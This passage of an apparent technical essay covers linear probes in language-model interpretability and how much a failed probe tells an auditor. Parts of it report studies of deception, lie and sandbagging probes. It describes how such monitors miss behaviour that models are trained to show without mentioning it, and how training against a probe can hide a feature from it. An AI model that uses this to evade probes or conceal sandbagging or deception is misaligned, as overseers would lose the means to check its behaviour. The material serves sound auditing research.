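Researchers mostly search for features with linear tools and publish what they find, so a feature that linear probes miss would rarely be reported. The model may also rely on something other than the copy of a feature that a probe reads. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tested this for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two language models. Removing the components that mattered only to the probe made its score collapse but hardly ever changed the model's behavior. When the components that mattered only to the output were removed, the generated text always changed, but the probe's score barely moved.

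More flexible probes could find features that linear ones miss, but so far they have found little. The kernel probes of Beaglehole and colleagues found no clear case of such a feature, and Lee and Kondor's large gains on Pythia came from a label they had constructed. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that MLP probes could extract more information than linear probes about which word an activation came from. But the MLP probes were also better at learning random labels, so part of their advantage was probably memorization.

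### Circles and curves

The best-known exceptions to the idea that each feature is a single direction are circles. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in calendar order. They found the circles by looking for clusters of similar directions in sparse autoencoders, which break each activation down into a few directions from a large dictionary. They count a circle as one two-dimensional feature because no rotation of its plane gives two coordinates that vary independently or that are never active together. By editing the circles, they also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward from a given day.

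A linear probe could pick out "Monday" even if a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the probe's score is the position along the direction from the centre to Monday. Monday scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.62 and the other days score less, so a threshold at 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. A straight line can also separate any run of adjacent days, such as the weekend. Engels and colleagues themselves call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

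A linear probe restricted to the plane of the circle would miss a label that alternates from one month to the next. The even-numbered months form a hexagon and the odd-numbered months form another with the same centre, so the two classes have the same mean. A quadratic probe on this plane would fail too, and a polynomial probe would need degree 6. But hardly anyone audits a model for such features, and the layer's other coordinates may well distinguish one month from the next.

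Open curves are similar to closed ones. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number predictions closely matched the distribution, so it had in effect estimated the mean and standard deviation. As the true mean increased from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a smooth curve.

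A linear probe that chose among nine possible means, where guessing would be right 11% of the time, was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. Probes trained on a small part of the range worked only there. One that Sarfati and colleagues trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 got steadily worse on pairs further up the range. So curvature in the representation, as well as overlap between features, may cause a probe to score badly on texts unlike its training texts.

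Curvature can make a value easier for a linear probe to read. If the nine means lay evenly along a straight line and were equally common, a yes-or-no linear probe for "the mean is 500" would fail, because the other eight values also average 500. If the line were bent into an arc, a flat boundary could separate the middle point from the others. The probe accuracies don't prove that this happens in Llama, since a probe that picks the highest of nine linear scores can also separate nine points on a straight line. Still, the example shows that a perfectly straight code can hide a feature from a linear probe, so being curved and being hidden from linear probes are different properties.

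### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

Csordás and colleagues found an encoding that is harder for linear probes to read. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. A GRU is an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps its memory in a single list of numbers, called its state.

The smallest networks stored each position in the sequence at its own scale, by adding each token's vector to the state after multiplying it by a factor that shrank as the sequence went on. The number 5.37 holds three digits in much the same way, and we can recover the 3 by first subtracting the 5. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because we have to remove the layers in order.

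They tested this idea by editing the state so that the network would repeat a different token at a chosen position. One edit swapped in a linear subspace from another sequence, using either one subspace per token or one per pair of adjacent tokens. The other subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both scaled for that position. The table gives the share of edits that worked.

| Numbers in the state | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Scaled token vectors |
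|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, yet only the scaled edit worked on them. This result refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, at least for GRUs.

These figures are for subspace edits, and a linear probe might not fail as completely. If the token vectors roughly add up, an onion code resembles the earlier example in which three features add 1, 2 and 4 to one coordinate. A linear probe should then read large-scale tokens easily and small-scale tokens only slightly better than chance.

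Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to use separate subspaces when they have enough room. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have less need to pack a sequence into one state, because attention gives them direct access to earlier tokens. State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network, must fit everything into one state, and Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with these models in mind.

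### One direction that steers for four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by John Hewitt, co-author of the structural probe, is the most direct recent challenge to the hypothesis in large language models. It starts from two principles set out by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same feature.

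Hewitt first looked for one direction v and four multipliers such that adding v at each length steers the model towards a different task, such as writing a response with negative sentiment, and none of the other three. If a vector's length represented intensity, a longer v should only produce a stronger version of the same behavior. Hewitt then looked for two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt found both kinds of vectors in widely used language models.

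Hewitt trained these vectors by gradient descent. The training objective rewards responses that fit the task and uses KL divergence to penalize moving the model's output probabilities too far.

One objection is that such vectors are unnatural. An activation has so many dimensions that an optimizer may be able to find a line through four useful regions that ordinary text never reaches. Adding a long vector also changes the activation's length. *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* cites several critics who argue that this can push activations outside their normal range and degrade the model.

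Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to consider the usual steering vectors more natural. People often compute them by subtracting one average activation from another, and Hewitt points out that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too. Vectors trained by gradient descent also steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes these counterexamples, and acknowledges that such a definition may exist.

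This is a good reply to anyone who treats successful steering as evidence for linear storage. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the directions a sparse autoencoder found for the same concepts in a small Gemma model. Across four steering methods and five layers, the matching direction was among a vector's top 20 components at most 0.4% of the time. If steering vectors mostly don't line up with a model's features, then successful steering is weak evidence about whether the model stores those features linearly. That includes Hewitt's unusual successes, which might otherwise count against linear storage.

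For probing, a reasonable test of whether a steering vector is natural is whether real inputs produce activations at the positions it steers to. Suppose they did, and a layer stored Hewitt's four tasks at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 along one axis, with 0 for no task and all five equally common. A linear probe would detect task 4 perfectly and task 1 with an AUC of 0.75. It would miss task 2 completely, because the other positions, 0, 1, 3 and 4, also average 2. A quadratic probe would find task 2 easily. But Hewitt's steering experiments can't show that any layer stores tasks this way, because the optimizer chose the positions.

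The experiments weaken the argument from how networks compute. A single unit may start with a weighted sum, but several layers together can evidently respond quite differently depending on a vector's length. So a model could use a feature stored by magnitude if training ever produced one. Auditors who check a probe by adding its direction to the activations should also try several strengths, since the effect at one strength may not carry over to another.

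### XORs that linear probes can read

XORs seem a good place to look for hidden features in language models, because XOR was the smallest example of a feature hidden from linear probes. In 2024, Marks found that linear probes usually succeeded on XORs, after expecting them to fail. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes directions for XORs of features as common in models and offers an explanation.

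Marks took statements about which country a city is in, with and without the word "not", and put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. The label was yes when exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared. This label has no obvious use to a model, but a linear probe on a layer of Llama 2 13B predicted it almost perfectly. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than the 75% that a linear classifier can reach on any balanced XOR, so the XOR direction came from training.

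One explanation, which another researcher proposed in reply, is that the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. To see why this would be enough, we can add a third coordinate equal to 0.1 × h₁h₂ to the four XOR points. This coordinate is −0.1 when the XOR feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent, so the class means now differ. A linear probe with a large weight on the third coordinate can then separate the classes, provided the noise there is small. An XOR stays hidden only if the class means coincide in every direction of the full state, which is unlikely to happen by accident in a layer with thousands of coordinates and many nonlinear steps behind it.

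This may not hold everywhere. In a preliminary attempt with a different model, another researcher combined the names with the sentiment of product reviews and got no higher than 75% on the XOR.

If linear probes can read XORs of features, features are less likely to be hidden, but successful probes are also less trustworthy. Suppose an auditor trains a probe for feature a on texts that all lack feature b. On these texts, "a XOR b" has the same value as a, so training doesn't separate the two, and the probe uses both directions. When b is present, the XOR has the opposite value to a. If both directions are equally strong, each adds +1 to the score of a training text that has a, for a total of 2. On a new text that has both features, the contributions are +1 and −1, so the score is 0 and doesn't indicate whether a is present.

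Probes often do better than this in practice, probably because the XOR direction is weaker. If it is a tenth as strong as the main direction, the trained probe also gives it a tenth of the weight, and the two scores become 1.01 and 0.99. In Marks's data, the XOR showed up only in minor principal components, while "Alice" and "not" were each visible in one of the top three. *Compressed Computation* found something similar in a toy network that computes ANDs of its inputs, where reading an XOR took a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as reading a single feature did. A probe with a penalty on large weights would therefore favour the single feature.

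Marks found that probes for whether a statement was true transferred well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements, but much less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. Auditors should therefore vary even properties that seem irrelevant to the label, because a probe can depend on a property that never changed in its training data.

### Neurons with one main job

BlueDot's puzzle encodes two features on one axis, food in the sign and country in the magnitude. Recent work on neurons suggests how features might share an axis in language models. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP block, a small network with hidden units called neurons. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and researchers call each sign a pole.

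In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how much attention one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job.

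Other papers report similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as the directions from sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or dominant role, though some mix unrelated roles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One of their neurons responds to both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". It does this only when its activation is negative.

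A linear probe can detect two features that a neuron represents with opposite signs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for texts about cooking, −3 for texts about law and 0 for everything else. A threshold at 1.5 detects cooking, and one at −1.5 detects law. But if the two topics are equally common, a linear probe can't read the label "cooking or law" from this neuron, because those texts average 0 like the rest. "Country" is hidden in the puzzle for the same reason.

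Cammarata's estimate therefore makes the puzzle's arrangement look less typical, but it doesn't rule it out, because a neuron whose two poles both serve the same concept would count as two poles that each serve one concept. Finding such neurons would require comparing the two poles of each neuron.

Auditors usually probe activations from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, rather than neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to store more features than dimensions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, so the absence of superposition in neurons doesn't rule it out in the stream. However, each neuron writes to the stream by adding a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. If most poles have a single function, then most of what the MLP blocks write is in linear form, and superposition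 alone seldom reduces a linear probe's accuracy to chance.

Interference between features may get worse as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If the number of active neurons roughly tracks the number of active features, a probe on a larger model faces interference from more features, although the model also has more dimensions to spread that interference over.

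### What an auditor should expect

For an ordinary concept in an ordinarily trained language model, an auditor should expect by default that if a layer represents the concept, a linear probe on the layer's full state will beat chance. Hidden features are possible, but none of these studies found a concept in such a model that a linear probe decoded only at chance while another probe decoded it well. The studies also didn't measure how often exceptions occur, so choosing a prior of 1% rather than 5% for an exception would be guesswork.

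An auditor should expect linear probes to miss some labels more often than others. A model may well store its confidence in an answer along a single direction, and a linear probe for "moderately confident" could then fail for the same reason as the probe for a mean of 500. The auditor can instead probe for high and low confidence separately. A linear probe is also more likely to miss labels that depend on whether two things match, such as a request and a response, because these labels have the structure of an XOR and the model may not have computed the match at the probed layer.

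Training history matters more than any of this. If developers penalized a model for whatever a linear probe could detect, or used an unlearning method that removes linearly readable information, the training favored losing the linear copy of a feature and keeping a nonlinear one. Results from ordinary models are then a poor guide, and the auditor should plan from the start for a feature that linear probes can't detect.

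## How much a failed probe tells an auditor

Linear probes can probably detect most concepts that an ordinary language model represents, so a failed probe is some evidence that the concept is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on the audit's sensitivity (the share of present features it detects), which auditors seldom measure.

### Bayes' rule for a null result

Suppose an auditor thinks, before running a probe, that a layer is as likely to represent a concept as not. The audit detects the feature in 95% of cases where it is present (its sensitivity) and reports it in 5% of cases where it is absent (its false-alarm rate). In 200 such audits, we expect the feature to be present 100 times, and the probe to miss it in 5 of those. In the other 100, we expect the probe to correctly find nothing 95 times. The feature is therefore present in 5 of the 100 null results, so after a null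 result there is still a 5% chance that the layer represents the concept.

If the sensitivity is only 50%, the probe misses 50 of the 100 present features. The feature is then present in 50 of the 145 null results, or about 34%.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any starting point:

odds of presence after a null result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The table applies it to three starting probabilities, with the false-alarm rate kept at 5%.

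| Sensitivity | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 32% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 65% |
| 50% | 6% | 34% | 83% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, the probe reports a feature equally often whether or not it is there, so a null result leaves the auditor's estimate unchanged. The last column matters for unlearning. The model certainly had the knowledge before unlearning, so an auditor who doubts the method might start from a 90% chance that the knowledge remains. Even with 95% sensitivity, a null result then leaves a one-in-three chance that it is still there. The false-alarm rate hardly matters for null results. Cutting it from 5% to 1% changes the 34% figure by less than one percentage point.

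Repeating an audit helps only if the second attempt can succeed where the first failed. Null results from two probes with 50% sensitivity would leave a 22% chance that the feature is present if the probes' misses were independent. But if both probes used the same bad labels, the second null result would add almost no information. Auditors therefore benefit from knowing what makes probes miss features, apart from the form in which the network stores them.

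### Labels that don't match what the model represents

A slightly wrong label can make a linear feature look nonlinear. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model receives only the list of moves, and the board is hard to work out from these because one move can flip distant discs. They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time and a small neural network 1.7%, which looked like good evidence that the model stored the board nonlinearly.

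In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found that linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model predicts moves for both players, and it represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc gives the reverse. Over a whole game both colours average about 0, so a linear probe for "black" learns nothing from this coordinate. This is the XOR pattern again, with whose turn it is as the second input.

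Linear probes worked very well with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies that rise from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that adding the probe's directions to the activations changed which moves the model predicted as legal, so the model uses this representation of the board. Nanda noticed that a linear probe was nearly perfect even with the old labels if it was trained only on black's turns or only on white's.

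The original linear probes still easily beat always answering "empty", which is wrong 47% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains where such a score comes from by first predicting the board from the moves alone, using who had placed a disc on each square and ignoring all flips. Adding the model's activations to the linear probe's inputs changed its accuracy by −0.001 with black and white labels, and by 0.180 with "mine" and "theirs". The black-and-white probe's score therefore looked like a partial success but was a null result on the question that matters here, whether the model had computed the flips.

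Anthropic researchers had similar trouble with a task much closer to ordinary language. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are in the line and whether the next word will fit. The team began with probes and patching but made little progress. They write that, in hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a fusion of the current position and the line width. They then looked at features that a dictionary-learning method had found without labels, and several of these tracked the number of characters in the line. A linear probe for that number explained 98.5% of its variance.

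Labels can also mislead a probe when two properties coincide in the training data. Suppose an auditor trains a truth probe only on conversations in which the model answers honestly. The true answer is then always the answer the model is about to give, and the probe may learn to detect either. If the model later answers falsely, a probe that learned to detect the model's upcoming answer will rank false answers above true ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist. Without such examples, a below-chance score doesn't show that the model has stopped representing which answer is true.

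*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found what looks like this failure in published probes. In a test designed to separate lying from compliance with instructions, nearly all the earlier lie probes scored below chance. A probe trained to distinguish truth from such confounders had a perfect AUC on the same data, so the activations contained the information needed to tell the two apart.

### The wrong layer or token

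The best layer to probe depends on the concept. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the performance of truth probes peaks at intermediate layers and then declines, more sharply in models trained only to predict text than in their chat versions. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed for words that mark gender, race, religion or age. When only some of the sentences contained such a word, the last layer was never the best one, and switching from it to the best layer raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.06. In five of eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was the first or second, probably because the evidence lay in individual words.

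The choice of token matters for similar reasons. Linear probes on chess models can read the board state at the full stop after a move number, but *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that some other characters hold little information about it. At the "f" in "Nf3", for example, the move is incomplete, so it isn't clear what the board should be. An auditor who averaged over all characters would mix informative characters with ones that hold almost no information about the board.

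The choice of layer and tokens sometimes makes little difference. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained deception probes in many ways and compared their AUCs. The layer explained 2.7% of the variation and the choice of tokens 0.6%, while the pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples explained 70.6%. An auditor whose deception probe fails should probably rewrite those instructions before scanning more layers.

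Scanning every layer raises sensitivity but produces more false alarms. Thirty independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 79% of the time. Scores at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real figure is lower. The auditor should still use one set of inputs to choose the layer and another to score the probe.

### Probes that rely on the text

A probe for a behavior may work only when the text reveals the behavior. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Removing text that revealed the behavior, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

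They also trained models to show a behavior without mentioning it. On these models, the bias probe had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and the sandbagging probe had an AUC of 0.51, compared with 0.89. An auditor who had measured the sandbagging probe's sensitivity on the unfiltered transcripts would have trusted its null results, but those results would have been nearly worthless on a model trained not to mention sandbagging.

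It is unclear what the silent models represent. A model trained to give wrong answers may do so without representing anything like "I am sandbagging", in which case the probe correctly found nothing and the auditor was looking for the wrong concept. Or the model may represent it in a way that a probe trained on explicit examples did not learn to detect. The result for the auditor is the same in both cases, because the probe missed behavior that was present.

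*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the authors removed highly predictive words. This isn't strictly a null result, because reversing the sign of the scores would raise the AUC above 0.90. The remaining text still contained information about the label, but the probe had learned to use it the wrong way.

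*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that its probes, which read six layers spread through the model, detected deception that the model had not put into words. Whether a probe can do this seems to depend on the behavior and the training examples, so an auditor has to test it on cases where the model shows the behavior in question without putting it into words.

### Too little data

Even a good probe can fail to beat chance convincingly on a small test set. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the standard error of the AUC is

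√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 100 of each, this is about 0.04. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs an AUC of at least 0.57, and it will detect a probe whose true AUC is 0.60 about 80% of the time. Weaker signals will usually go undetected.

The formula assumes a single held-out test set. Many auditors instead use cross-validation, which puts each example in the test set in turn and pools the scores. Hai and Li ran this procedure on pure noise and found that the AUC varied 17% to 31% more than the formula predicts. They recommend multiplying the standard error by 1.4 to be safe. The smallest AUC that an auditor can reliably detect with 100 examples per class then rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

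A low AUC doesn't have to mean that the model represents the feature weakly. Perhaps only a few of the inputs contain any evidence of it. Hai and Li call the share that do the purity, α, and derive the highest AUC that any linear probe can reach:

AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here s is the distance between the two groups of marked inputs in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number is below x. The three terms correspond to drawing one positive and one negative example where both carry evidence, only one does, or neither does. In the last case, the probe can only guess.

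In the language models Hai and Li measured, s was between 8 and 40, so both values of Φ are practically 1. The formula then becomes 1 − (1 − α)²/2, because the probe ranks the pair correctly whenever at least one example carries evidence. The table shows the resulting AUC and roughly how many test examples an auditor needs to detect it 80% of the time.

| Inputs with evidence | Highest AUC | Test examples per class |
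|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 110 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 430 |
| 2% | 0.520 | 2,600 |

These numbers are for an ideal probe. Real probes do somewhat worse because they have to learn the direction from limited training data. Across six language models and four attributes, Hai and Li's linear probes had an AUC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations when every sentence contained a marker. When 30% of sentences did, the AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the predicted 0.755. The models were the same in both tests, so the lower scores reflect the audit's texts rather than how well the models represent gender or religion.

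The formula's limit also applies to nonlinear probes if the inputs form normally distributed clusters of the same shape, with the unmarked cluster halfway between the other two. A more flexible probe can't extract evidence the inputs don't contain, and with few examples it can easily do worse than a linear one. Hai and Li compared three kinds of probe in 72 settings with 300 examples each, in which 10%, 30% or all of the sentences carried a marker. With the standard error widened as described, linear probes detected the attribute in 69 settings, small neural networks in 53 and kernel probes in 46.

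If we treat these counts as sensitivities and start from a 50% chance that the feature is present, a null result lowers that chance to 4% for the linear probe, 22% for the neural network and 28% for the kernel probe. These attributes come from marked words and suit a linear probe well, so the ranking might reverse for a feature like the puzzle's "country".

### What access, data and compute add

Goyal and colleagues audited language models for lying. A probe with one hidden layer reached an average AUC of 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. A probe with no hidden layers reached only 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Using a probe 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035.

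The balance was different in their other two tasks, which used small classifiers. Auditors estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups needed more queries and larger probes. Seeing inside the model helped little, because that difference is defined by the model's outputs. The other task was to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction had an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance level, however much data or compute they had. A null result under those conditions is therefore no evidence that the developer returned the right responses.

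A probe trained with more data and access can still miss cases unlike its training examples. Goyal and colleagues trained lie probes on models that had been told to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the new ones. In one setting, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.47. More training data tended to make the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lies, perhaps because they fit the training lies more closely.

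### Positive controls

Auditors usually measure an audit's sensitivity by running it on positive controls. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of steering vectors, ran its positive controls after its main experiments but reports them first, because a negative audit means nothing until someone has shown that a model could pass the test.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) is a good example of how a control can change the verdict. Sion tested whether a language model represents the path it doesn't take. Gemma 4 31B was given the rules of a small maze-like graph and chose one of two first moves, and Sion applied a probe to its activations just before the answer. In the relevant version, one state on the unchosen branch led to a reward and another led to a dead end. The two states swapped roles between paired mazes, and the probe had to tell which was which.

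The probe's accuracy was 0.479, where chance is 0.5. As a control, Sion also tested whether the probe could pick out a state on the chosen route from twelve candidates, and set a threshold of 0.80 in advance. The probe reached only 0.399 on the control, so Sion classified the null result as inconclusive.

Sion then added 3,000 mazes and chose a new layer by its score on the control, without looking at the unchosen route. On fresh mazes the control reached 0.886. A second control, for where the chosen route led next, reached 0.756. Accuracy on the unchosen route was still only 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557. Only the second of the two nearly identical null results is informative, because the controls had by then shown that the probe could read similar facts from the same activations. Sion still doesn't conclude that the model lacks the representation, since the result covers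 one kind of probe at one position.

A control can fail too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined a test of whether removing a direction from a model's activations harms the model's predictions about a concept. The paper's positive control was to remove directions calculated to matter for that concept.

| Model and layer | Controls detected | Controls with the wrong effect |
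|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |

In the last row, removing the direction nearly always hurt other predictions more than those about the concept. This means the control failed, so the 7% isn't a valid measure of the test's sensitivity. The first two rows are valid and differ by 21 points within one model, so an auditor who uses a sensitivity figure from another layer could be quite wrong.

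Detecting a handful of controls is weak evidence that an audit is sensitive. An audit with a sensitivity of 65% would detect seven out of seven controls about 5% of the time. To rule out a sensitivity below 95% at the same 5% level, the auditor has to detect 59 out of 59. The controls should also occur about as often as the target and be about as explicit in the text. This is a lot of work, which may be why so few audits report a sensitivity.

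### The smallest detectable effect

An auditor can also measure sensitivity by planting a feature, for example by giving real activations random labels and adding a small shift in one direction to those labelled positive. The auditor then runs the whole audit repeatedly with shifts of different sizes. The smallest shift that the audit detects in 80% of runs is a natural figure to report with a null result.

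*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tested its method on synthetic data with planted improvements in log loss. With 10,000 examples, one of its statistics reached 80% power at an improvement of about 0.003 to 0.005, which is very small compared with the log loss of 0.69 from guessing a balanced label. But the study's final rule required several conditions to hold together, and the paper points out that the power of one statistic doesn't establish the power of the whole rule. If an audit reports a feature only when three tests agree, the auditor has to measure how often all three succeed together.

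Simulated activations can make an audit look better than it is. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) developed a probe audit for contamination, which means that a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. In simulations, the audit reached 80% power when the planted signal was worth one or two points of accuracy. But it detected no contamination when Braun tried it on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions.

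Part of the problem was the baseline that the audit subtracts to correct for differences between the two sets of questions. On real text, the estimate of this baseline varied more than the result it was meant to correct. When Braun accounted for this variation, the study's only significant p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The problem hadn't appeared in the simulations because they gave the audit an unrealistically good measure of how the texts differed. Since the test models had certainly seen the questions, a null result from this audit would be weak evidence that another model hadn't seen them.

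A useful report of a null result gives readers enough information to apply Bayes' rule themselves. For example, it might state that a linear probe at the last token of layer 20 had an AUC of 0.51 on 400 examples per class, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.55. It might add that the audit could detect an AUC of 0.55 in 80% of runs and that it found 57 of 59 controls. It should also state what share of the inputs contained evidence of the feature, because if only 5% did, even a perfectly represented feature could produce an AUC no higher than 0.55.

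These figures apply only to features stored in the same way as the controls. In BlueDot's puzzle, the linear probe read all seven controls almost perfectly but missed "country". Training a model against a probe can also make a null result from that probe less informative. An auditor who thinks a present feature has a 10% chance of being stored in a form linear probes can't read should assume a sensitivity of at most 90%. If the feature had a 50% chance of being present before the test, a null result then leaves at least a 9.5% chance, and more data for the same probe won't lower that minimum.

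## Why a more flexible probe does not settle the question

An auditor whose linear probe fails can train a stronger one. In BlueDot's puzzle, an MLP probe read "country" almost perfectly from the layer where the linear probe scored at chance. But a stronger probe can also compute more of the feature itself, so its success is weaker evidence about what the network represents.

Suppose one coordinate of a layer is 1 for texts about medicine and −1 for other texts, and a second is 1 for questions and −1 for statements. The auditor's label is yes for medical statements and non-medical questions. This is the XOR pattern, so a linear probe fails. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, whose sum is

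ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

The sum is 2 when the coordinates differ and 0 when they match, so the probe is always right, even if the network never combines the two facts. Another network might produce the same activations at this layer and then compute the sum in its next layer, much as BlueDot's network does for "country". Every probe on this layer would score the same on both networks. An auditor has to examine the later computation to tell them apart, as the puzzle's solvers did with their interventions.

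### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation in the language model ELMo. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever it appeared, so "walk" might count as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

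| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, but 21.6 points better on the random ones. Much of its high accuracy could therefore come from memorization. Cutting it to 10 hidden units made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

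Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe that memorizes.

Researchers still use control tasks, which assign each word a random tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, uses one for part-of-speech tagging. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that "love" is either always a noun or always a verb in a control task, while in English it can be both. The best strategy for the control task is to memorize each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. The control therefore measures how well a probe memorizes words, and a probe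 that worked out grammar from context by itself could still look selective.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model to do the labelling instead of training a separate classifier. This method got 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. A comparison with randomly initialized models had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that the activations contain nothing that helps with random tags. The activations usually make it easy to identify the word, so a control score depends on the layer as well as on the probe.

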